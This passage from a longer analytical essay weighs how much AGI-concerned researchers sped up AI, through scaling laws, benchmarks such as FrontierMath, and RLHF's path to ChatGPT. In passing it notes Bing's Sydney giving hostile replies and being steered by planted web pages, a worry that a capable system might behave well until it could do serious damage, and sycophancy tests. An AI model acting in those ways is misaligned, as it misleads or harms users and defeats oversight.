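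OpenAI kept using the general method after the paper's main authors had left. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a scaling law to much smaller training runs, some of which used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the law predicted its final loss with high accuracy. A company can more easily justify paying for a very expensive run if it can forecast the result.

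The Baidu result shows that a team could discover scaling laws without any concern about AGI, and more than two years before OpenAI did. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), from a third line of work, also tries to predict how much a network's error changes as the network grows, and names the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier research. OpenAI added laws for model size and computation in transformers, plus a rule for dividing a computing budget. Unlike Baidu, it then acted on these findings by training GPT-3.

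But Baidu's work may have been influenced by Amodei, who worked there before he co-wrote the OpenAI paper. Hestness and his colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition study led by Amodei as earlier evidence that error falls as a power of the amount of data. If he helped to spread the idea within Baidu, he influenced both discoveries. The citation alone doesn't establish that he did, since the Baidu team also cites similar findings from 2001.

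### Why OpenAI's researchers scaled up

Several people who worked on scaling at OpenAI and later founded Anthropic have said that safety was a large part of their reason for scaling models. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders, one says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it to work. LessWrong users who quoted the recording attribute this remark to Amodei.

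Another founder, whom the same users identify as Chris Olah, adds that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasts of AI progress would help people take the team and safety seriously. Amodei replies, "Correct." One of the founders also recalls hoping that language models would have to absorb people's unstated knowledge about the world, which would make it easier for AI systems to understand human values.

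The founders made these statements years later, when they were running a company whose reputation depends on its commitment to safety, so they had an obvious interest in remembering their capabilities work as safety work. Yet Amodei gave much the same explanation in 2019, before GPT-3 or Anthropic existed. He told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". He is therefore unlikely to have invented the motive afterwards, although "the whole reason" is probably an exaggeration.

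The introduction to the scaling laws paper doesn't mention safety. Kaplan and his colleagues present language as a natural domain for the study of AI and ask how performance depends on size, data and computation. Researchers rarely explain in a technical paper why they chose their careers, so the omission doesn't contradict the founders. But it means the motive column in the table can miss reasons that mattered to the people involved.

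People who worked on the same paper can have had different reasons. When a colleague asked Kaplan why he works on AI, he said he had been doing physics for a long time, got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei had shown him results from AI models until he agreed that they were very general. Kaplan was one of the two researchers who led the scaling laws project, so Amodei's concern about AGI may have contributed more by leading Amodei to recruit Kaplan than by motivating Kaplan.

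One founder's story shows how concern about AGI could lead a person to become a capabilities engineer. In 2016 the founder wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't especially good at mathematics. Some advisers said safety work required great skill in decision theory, and others doubted that very powerful AI was coming. OpenAI offered the founder a way to contribute to safety by doing engineering. Without the concern about AGI, the founder might have stayed in start-ups.

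Some people backed GPT-3 for other reasons. By Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as it could but delay the release, to gain a lead over less careful rivals. Many researchers at the company doubted that his plan to train on ten thousand processors at once would work, and some preferred to scale more gradually.

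Given those doubts, Amodei probably did make GPT-3 larger or earlier than it would otherwise have been. It is less clear which of his beliefs was responsible. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said that his group at OpenAI had held two beliefs more strongly than most people there. The first was that models would keep improving with more computation, almost without limit. The second was that scaling would not be enough, because computation doesn't give a model its values. The first belief is reason enough to build GPT-3, and Sutskever seems to have acted on it. The second gave Amodei's group another reason to want a powerful model quickly.

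One of the founders says the two beliefs are connected, because people who care about safety must first believe that AI could become very powerful. The founder, who came from physics, had the impression that AI's earlier failures had made researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. If this account is right, worry about AGI gave people a reason to take seriously a possibility that their colleagues avoided.

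Another founder says that a seemingly wise consensus is often herd behaviour, and that someone who bets against it contributes a great deal even if they are right only half the time, because nobody else is making the same contribution. This is the neglected-belief argument, and the people making it are ones whose bet paid off.

### How much did each advance matter?

The eight advances were not equally important, so counting them gives only a rough idea of the group's share. Several studies measure the importance of an advance by how much computation it saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as a twofold gain.

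Ho and his colleagues applied this approach to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms would have produced a gain of about 22,000-fold over nine years. The transformer accounts for a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

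These studies compare gains on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. Two successive tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each counts as half of it. On this scale, the transformer accounted for about 20% of all algorithmic progress in the period. The method infers progress from broad trends across many models, so it can't reliably measure most other individual innovations, as Ho and his colleagues acknowledge.

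*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations by removing recent improvements from small transformers and measuring how much more computation the models then needed for training. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and together they produced less than a tenfold gain. The paper also compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one.

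Extrapolating to the computing power available in 2023, Gundlach and his colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Size of the gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Switch from OpenAI's scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |

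Google or DeepMind made the advances in the first two rows, and Google adapted mixture-of-experts to language models. Even if AGI-concerned researchers had invented everything else in the last row, their share of these gains would be less than 12%. Part of the 16% comes from correcting their own paper.

These figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with at most about 29 million parameters, and a small error in measuring how fast the LSTM improves with scale would change the 352-fold estimate a lot. The study also leaves out reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which by another estimate gives about a tenfold gain, and fine-tuning methods such as RLHF, which can make a model much more useful without making its original training more efficient. Safety researchers did more on fine-tuning than on network design, so the omission probably understates the group's share.

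The innovations on the list may matter less than better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined publicly known training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, at a fairly small scale, and concluded that most pretraining progress came from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar view based on experience in the field. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that most of the gain might come from data quality, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of total progress almost tenfold.

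Lists of published advances also miss methods that companies keep to themselves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effects of computation, progress shared across the field and methods specific to one company. Their sample contained 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026). In one comparison, the training computation needed to reach a modest benchmark score fell about fiftyfold, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally. Some of that private work took place at companies with many employees concerned about AGI, but outsiders can't tell who did it.

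### Who gets credit for scale?

The case that AGI-concerned researchers contributed a lot rests mainly on their work in scaling up models. Ho and his colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance gains they studied to larger models and more data, and the rest to algorithms. They estimate that scale accounts for about 93% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Little in GPT-3's design was new, and its developers contributed the decision to build it and the engineering that made it possible.

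Scale and algorithms also depend on each other, so there is more than one way to divide the credit between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them.

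Suppose A and T both start at 10, so capability is 100. Raising A alone to 100 changes nothing. Raising T alone to 100 takes capability to 1,000, and raising both takes it to 10,000. The better algorithm therefore has no effect if it comes before the extra computation, but multiplies capability by ten if it comes after. Ho and his colleagues average over the two possible orders, which here gives the algorithm a quarter of the credit on a logarithmic scale and computation three-quarters.

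Experiments by Gundlach and his colleagues suggest that the transformer is an algorithm of this kind. If so, Google's invention became much more valuable because others were willing to train enormous models with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that growing budgets may have led researchers to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. The people who pushed for scale could therefore have influenced innovations credited to others.

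There is some evidence of this kind of influence at DeepMind. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former research lead in OpenAI's safety group, moved there in October 2019 and circulated a memo about the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led the company to put more resources into them. Chinchilla came out of DeepMind's later work on such models, so AGI-concerned researchers may deserve some indirect credit for it, even though it corrected their earlier work.

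However, computation was growing quickly before any of these people scaled up a language model. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* recounts that in the mid-2010s, some of its future founders noticed that the computation used in the largest training runs was already growing tenfold each year. They later contributed to this trend but did not start it. The growth of computation in language models jumped in about 2018 and 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and then returned to roughly its earlier rate. One would expect such a jump if a few believers had moved a large investment forward by a year or two. But other companies were also building larger models in those years, so the timing alone can't show who caused it.

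The group's share of progress therefore depends heavily on how much of the growth in scale it gets credit for. Suppose that scale produced 80% of progress, and that AGI-concerned researchers made up 1% of the field and contributed only through scale. If they were responsible for a tenth of the growth in scale, they would have produced 8% of progress, or 8 times the average per researcher. If they were responsible for only a hundredth, they would have produced 0.8%, slightly less than the average per researcher. None of the studies that divide progress among its sources measures how much of the growth in scale this group was responsible for.

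Long author lists also make it hard to assign credit. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" has ten authors, four of whom became founders of Anthropic (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei). These four get 40% of the credit if it is divided equally, but 100% if it all goes to Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research. The paper's list of contributions shows why neither figure is satisfactory. Radford, for example, helped develop the software and datasets, without which the experiments could hardly have happened.

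### Do benchmarks and forecasts speed up progress?

Amodei's team at OpenAI wanted its forecasts to make people take safety seriously, but the scaling laws also gave developers a reason to build larger models. One LessWrong commenter wrote that this might be the most dramatic example ever of a forecast affecting the outcome. The commenter worried that alignment researchers who now build benchmarks and evaluations could be having a similar effect.

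The concern applies to METR and to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems. In the 2026 LessWrong exchange, the participant who thought that independent thinkers still drive AI progress also argued that Barnes underestimates METR's contribution to it.

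A benchmark can directly help developers who train on its problems or on similar ones. This matters more now that developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which needs many problems whose answers a program can check. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* lists the switch to this kind of training as one of the few recent algorithmic changes with a massive impact, and stresses that it depends on the datasets. People who write hard problems with checkable answers are therefore making something developers want.

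FrontierMath is the best evidence that developers value such work. Meyer reports that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Meyer also reports that Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing the funding until OpenAI unveiled its model o3 in December 2024. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI said that it had kept back some problems to check the results independently, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

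None of this establishes that FrontierMath made o3 better. Comparing o3's scores on the problems OpenAI had seen with its scores on the others could help show whether the company trained on the ones it had seen, but not whether a prestigious benchmark led it to put more effort into mathematics, or whether o3 would have improved just as much without one.

Forecasts and measurements might also attract money and talent. An investor who sees time horizons rising steadily has more reason to expect that the next model will be worth paying for. Testing this would require finding investors or developers who changed their plans because of METR's results, then asking whether the companies' own announcements would have persuaded them anyway.

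The usual reply is that the effect is small compared with the benefit. Developers test their own models constantly, so they probably learn less from METR's results than governments and the public do. Unlike a scaling law, a time horizon gives no guidance on how to build a better model. Some safety policies also can't work without capability tests. In *Building Anthropic*, the founders describe how Amodei and Christiano discussed such a policy in late 2022, under which a company would test its models at a series of thresholds and add stronger safety and security measures as the models became more capable.

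This reply is more convincing for METR's time horizons than for FrontierMath. A time horizon mostly describes what a finished model can do. With FrontierMath, a leading developer received hundreds of expert-written problems with solutions, and only a verbal agreement limited how it could use them.

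## Safety research that made models more useful: the case of RLHF

RLHF is the standard example of safety research that also made models more useful. It changes how an already trained model behaves, so the evidence for its importance comes from users' preferences and the success of products built with it.

### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text often fails to do what people ask. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it responded with three more writing assignments. A web page might well continue that way, but the response is useless to someone who wants a story.

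It is hard to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. RLHF turns these judgements into a training signal. The version that OpenAI used in 2022 had three steps:

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the language model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings and can then give any answer a score.
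3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm (Schulman's PPO) adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

The reward model's scores work much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then:

probability that a person prefers the first = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

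If two texts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then judge far more text than people could. For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used about 60,000 human comparisons to train summarisation models on two million samples (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

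A model trained only to please the reward model can drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. Ziegler's team therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the original model)

The penalty grows as the new model comes to favour answers that the original would rarely have written, and β sets its strength.

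### From a 2015 post to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. In his January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can misjudge consequences and a capable system might behave well until it could do serious damage. He wanted a working version so that researchers could start solving these problems.

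Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to objected that human evaluations were too expensive to train on, and many alignment researchers agreed. This is close to the neglected-belief argument, since Christiano's concern about AGI gave him a reason to pursue something that others had dismissed. But the belief that proved useful was that a small amount of human feedback would be enough, and someone could believe that without fearing AGI.

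When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a demonstration with simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues then trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, and most tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

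"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives a safety motive in its introduction. Christiano and his co-authors cite concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values, and say that communicating our real objectives to machines would be a significant step towards addressing them. They also write that being able to train systems on poorly defined goals "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", so they expected the method to help capabilities as well as safety.

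Learning from human preferences predates the work of Christiano and colleagues. Their algorithm takes the same basic approach as papers that Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014, and other researchers had worked on similar problems since at least 2011. The earlier systems handled small problems and often relied on hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks, so this is another case, like scaling laws, in which AGI-concerned researchers scaled up an existing idea.

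Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language models by the first half of 2018. Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, using older LSTM networks, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI about the same time. He hoped to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models.

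Ziegler and colleagues published that team's first results, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue stories in a requested style with only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters didn't prefer its summaries to the article's first three sentences.

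Ziegler's team at OpenAI mention that Böhm and colleagues were doing similar work at the same time. Böhm's group also learned a reward function from human evaluations of summaries and used it to train a model. OpenAI's version was larger and covered more tasks, but other researchers had thought of training language models this way by 2019.

After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. For its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. Christiano remembers polishing this work until it seemed ready for use in a product. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe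 eventually led. When Christiano left at the start of 2021, Leike, who had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind, took over the team.

The product work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as team leads. ChatGPT followed at the end of November 2022, and Christiano believes Schulman's team built it.

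Researchers concerned about AGI clearly led the development of RLHF. They included Christiano, Amodei, Leike, Irving and Legg (a co-author of the 2017 paper). Radford and Schulman are harder to classify. Adding RLHF to the eight advances listed earlier would raise the number clearly led by concerned researchers from two of eight to three of nine.

### What human feedback added to GPT-3

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote and ranked answers to requests, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. The training data included about 13,000 requests with example answers, 33,000 with ranked answers and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

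Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request.

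This improvement took little extra computation. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used in GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues, who were an alignment team, made a commercial case for their own research. They concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending.

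In the comparison with GPT-3, raters judged how well the models handled customers' requests, many of which asked for writing or ideas. They were not testing whether the small model knew more or could solve harder problems, so the result does not mean that RLHF is generally as useful as a hundredfold increase in size. On several standard language tests, RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training into RLHF.

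RLHF therefore probably advanced capabilities more through products and investment than by making models more intelligent. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano similarly writes that RLHF doesn't seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to catastrophic risk, but that it has an indirect effect because it makes AI systems more useful.

The InstructGPT experiments also show how much RLHF added beyond imitation. Raters preferred the RLHF model to one trained only on people's written answers 73.4% of the time. On the chess-like scale above, that is a lead of about 1.0 points, compared with about 1.7 for an 85% preference over GPT-3. Imitation therefore accounted for about 40% of the total improvement and RLHF for about 60%. This split is approximate because leads on the scale don't add exactly. The same method predicts that raters would prefer InstructGPT to a model trained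 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, 87% of the time, but they did so only 78% of the time.

A company without RLHF could also have paid for many more written answers, or better ones. The result suggests that RLHF was clearly better than the imitation OpenAI tried, but it doesn't show how RLHF would have compared with the best imitation a company could have paid for.

### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

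Christiano argued in his 2023 post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation works nearly as well. He also expected little spillover from safety research in general, because safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding people brings diminishing returns. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

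Oliver Habryka, one of the two LessWrong users who claimed that the safety community had a large effect on AI timelines, cited RLHF as an example. He said it was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. When he learned that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

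Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, and anyone could try it easily. It also surprised people because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

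They also counted investment differently. Habryka included the internal spending of companies such as Google and Microsoft, and guessed that the total was $200–500 billion a year. He thought that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, products accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount. Another commenter thought these totals were too high and guessed that the major companies would together invest closer to $50 billion in 2023.

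In what is apparently his reply, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment, on Habryka's broad definition, by 2–5%. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AGI by one to four weeks in total. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

| | Habryka | Christiano (the figure in weeks is apparently his) |
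|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Part played by RLHF | At least half of ChatGPT's impact | Supervised training would have had a very similar effect |

Christiano had also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more variation in investment than there is. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the transformer and the release of GPT-3 all mattered too. One reply was that individual effects can add up to more than the total. If two founders would each have failed without the other, each one's counterfactual contribution is the whole company, and the two contributions add up to 200%. Another reply was that when effects are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total variation. A hundred independent factors that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of $100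 billion, because the square root of 100 × 10² is 100. Habryka's figure for ChatGPT is therefore possible, but these replies don't show that it is correct.

### Evidence from other models

In 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which it had trained to imitate model outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. One commenter who had used OpenAI's models almost daily for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, and thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue as soon as it came out.

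These impressions don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Both of the newer models used a better base model than GPT-3, so part of the earlier improvement came from the base model rather than either kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI may also have made other changes to text-davinci-003. Even the alternative to RLHF relied on human ratings of the model's own outputs, which some participants thought should count as a kind of reinforcement learning. Without RLHF research, that alternative might not have been ready either.

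One participant suggested that RLHF and supervised training differ only modestly in how well they produce good responses, but more in how well they prevent bad ones. This could matter a lot commercially, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care less about its average answer than about the worst answer it is likely to give a journalist.

Microsoft introduced Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. A participant who appears to be Habryka argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". If so, companies needed RLHF to turn such a model into a product they could sell.

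But the claim about Sydney's training came from a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern also thought that Microsoft had trained it badly. Another participant agreed, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages there to influence its behaviour. Poor data or the search function might therefore have caused its failure. Even if the guess was right, Sydney is weak evidence about what a careful company could have done without RLHF.

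### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano thought other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He expected that Schulman would have built something equally good for ChatGPT, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

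Both could be right about the counterfactual each had in mind. If Schulman would have done the work in Christiano's place, Christiano's own contribution was small. But if Schulman also counts as AGI-concerned, the group's contribution could still be large, because without the group, Schulman wouldn't have been there to replace him.

Habryka also observed that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF process before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. But Böhm's group had trained a summariser in much the same way by 2019, so other labs probably did not lack the idea. They may not have thought RLHF worth the trouble, or may have lacked a model good enough to benefit from it.

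Habryka remembered Christiano arguing that the lack of RLHF couldn't be an important commercial obstacle, because capabilities researchers would already be working on it if it were, though Habryka said he might be misremembering. If the neglected-belief argument is right, this reasoning fails whenever the field has overlooked a valuable problem. ChatGPT's success is some evidence that the industry had overlooked the value of a pleasant, well-behaved chatbot, whether or not RLHF was the only way to build one.

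### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano later added a footnote to his post with a "wild guess" about his influence. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

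The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. In a field of 20,000 people, the average share of progress is 0.005%, so 0.3% is 60 times the average. In a field of 100,000, it is 300 times. If he meant 0.2%, the multiples are 40 and 200.

These figures probably understate Christiano's multiple, because they compare his counterfactual effect with the average researcher's share of the work. If others would have done four-fifths of an average researcher's work anyway, the average counterfactual contribution in a field of 20,000 falls to 0.001%, and his multiple rises from 60 to 300.

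We can't learn much about RLHF alone from Christiano's estimate, because it also covers early language model training. In the exchange with Habryka, he said that the strongest argument against his side's impact was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models, and that RLHF mattered less. The few days in his estimate may therefore come mostly from direct capabilities work.

The case of RLHF is even weaker evidence about the average AGI-concerned researcher, because people discuss Christiano's effect precisely because he was unusually influential. If he had advanced capabilities 60 times as much as the average AI researcher, and the other 99 members of a group of 100 had each matched that average, the group's average would be only 1.6 times as much. For it to reach 10 times, about 15 of the 100 would need to have been as influential as he was.

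Doing the calculation for everyone who worked on RLHF avoids some, but not all, of this selection. Christiano, Ziegler, Ouyang and their co-authors on the 2017, 2019 and 2022 papers were 28 people in total. About 2,200 days passed between the start of 2017 and the release of ChatGPT, so if progress were divided equally among a field of 20,000 people, each person's share would be 0.11 days. The table divides two possible effects of RLHF equally among the 28. The first row uses the lowest share that Habryka gave to RLHF. The second uses an illustrative figure for a view like Christiano's, and assumes that RLHF was responsible for a tenth of ChatGPT's effect.

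| Effect of RLHF through ChatGPT | Total acceleration | Multiple in a field of 20,000 | Multiple in a field of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 8–16 weeks | 28–56 days | 9–18 | 45–91 |
| A tenth of 1–4 weeks | 0.7–2.8 days | 0.2–0.9 | 1.1–4.5 |

RLHF researchers were far more productive than average at advancing capabilities if the first row is right, but roughly average if the second is. Neither row includes RLHF's effect on later models or the 28 people's other work. Some of the 28 may not have been concerned about AGI, and many people who helped to build ChatGPT aren't included. Still, whether RLHF, the most famous spillover, supports the claim of a high multiple depends on whether Habryka's or Christiano's view is closer to the truth.

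### Is RLHF typical of safety research?

Suppose that safety researchers carry out 50 projects of equal size, and that 49 of them each advance capabilities a tenth as much as an ordinary capabilities project does. If the last one, like RLHF, has 20 times the effect of an ordinary capabilities project, the average for all 50 is about half that of capabilities research. If it has 100 times the effect, the average is about twice that of capabilities research. Whether safety researchers advance capabilities more than average can depend on the size of one success, even when nearly all their projects have little effect.

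RLHF was unusual even within Christiano's own research programme in how soon it made models more useful. He had hoped it would lead quickly to debate and to methods that break hard questions into easier ones. He expected these to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up work therefore can't have done much for the products of the time.

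In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked a related question about a much wider range of safety research. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability improvements as progress on safety. To find out where this could happen, they tested whether more capable models also do better on safety tests.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's scores into a single capabilities score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The capabilities score captured about 71% of it. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they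 are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Quality of conversation, as a measure of alignment with human preferences (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI (GPQA) | 77.7% |
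| Avoiding bias in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written by people to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the 12 capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several of the safety benchmarks correlated with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary capabilities tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly measure capability.

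The result depends on the test as well as the subject. Calibration means knowing how likely one's answers are to be right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards models for getting more answers right, so a developer can improve it without making the model any better at judging its own uncertainty. Ren's team therefore recommend that people who create safety benchmarks measure this correlation instead of relying on arguments about what a test should capture.

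RLHF belongs to the half of safety research that is closely tied to capabilities. People prefer competent assistants, so training a model to satisfy them also tends to make it more useful. Ren's team make a similar criticism of scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided. They say that effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic took up this work while most of the field showed little interest. They think many of its methods are repackaged ways of improving performance on mathematics and question answering. If so, AGI-concerned researchers may have advanced capabilities through scalable oversight too, although benchmark correlations can't show how much it sped up progress.

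A more basic limit is that the correlations compare finished models. A high correlation mainly suggests that making a model more capable will raise its safety score. It is weaker evidence of spillover, in which safety research makes models more capable. For example, larger models usually do better on TruthfulQA, but a researcher could raise a model's score with a method that doesn't improve its other abilities.

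Ren's team counted benchmarks, so "around half" doesn't mean that half of all safety research advances capabilities. The count doesn't measure how many people work on each problem. It also leaves out transparency research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, because the team could study only areas with established benchmarks.

Safety research that correlates weakly with capabilities can still have commercial effects. Larger models in the study were not generally better at resisting attempts to defeat their safeguards, so by this measure work on safeguards is distinct from capabilities research. But a company may refuse to release a powerful chatbot until it can prevent embarrassing or dangerous answers. If the participant in the 2023 thread was right that preventing bad responses is what makes a chatbot fit to release, work on safeguards could speed up AI by the same route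 as RLHF, without raising models' scores on tests of knowledge or reasoning.

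## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People worried about AGI helped to start the companies that developed RLHF. If they also deserve some credit for the companies themselves, they could be responsible for much more AI progress than the techniques they developed. But it is easy to exaggerate a person's role in founding a company, because everyone involved can claim to have been essential.

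### DeepMind

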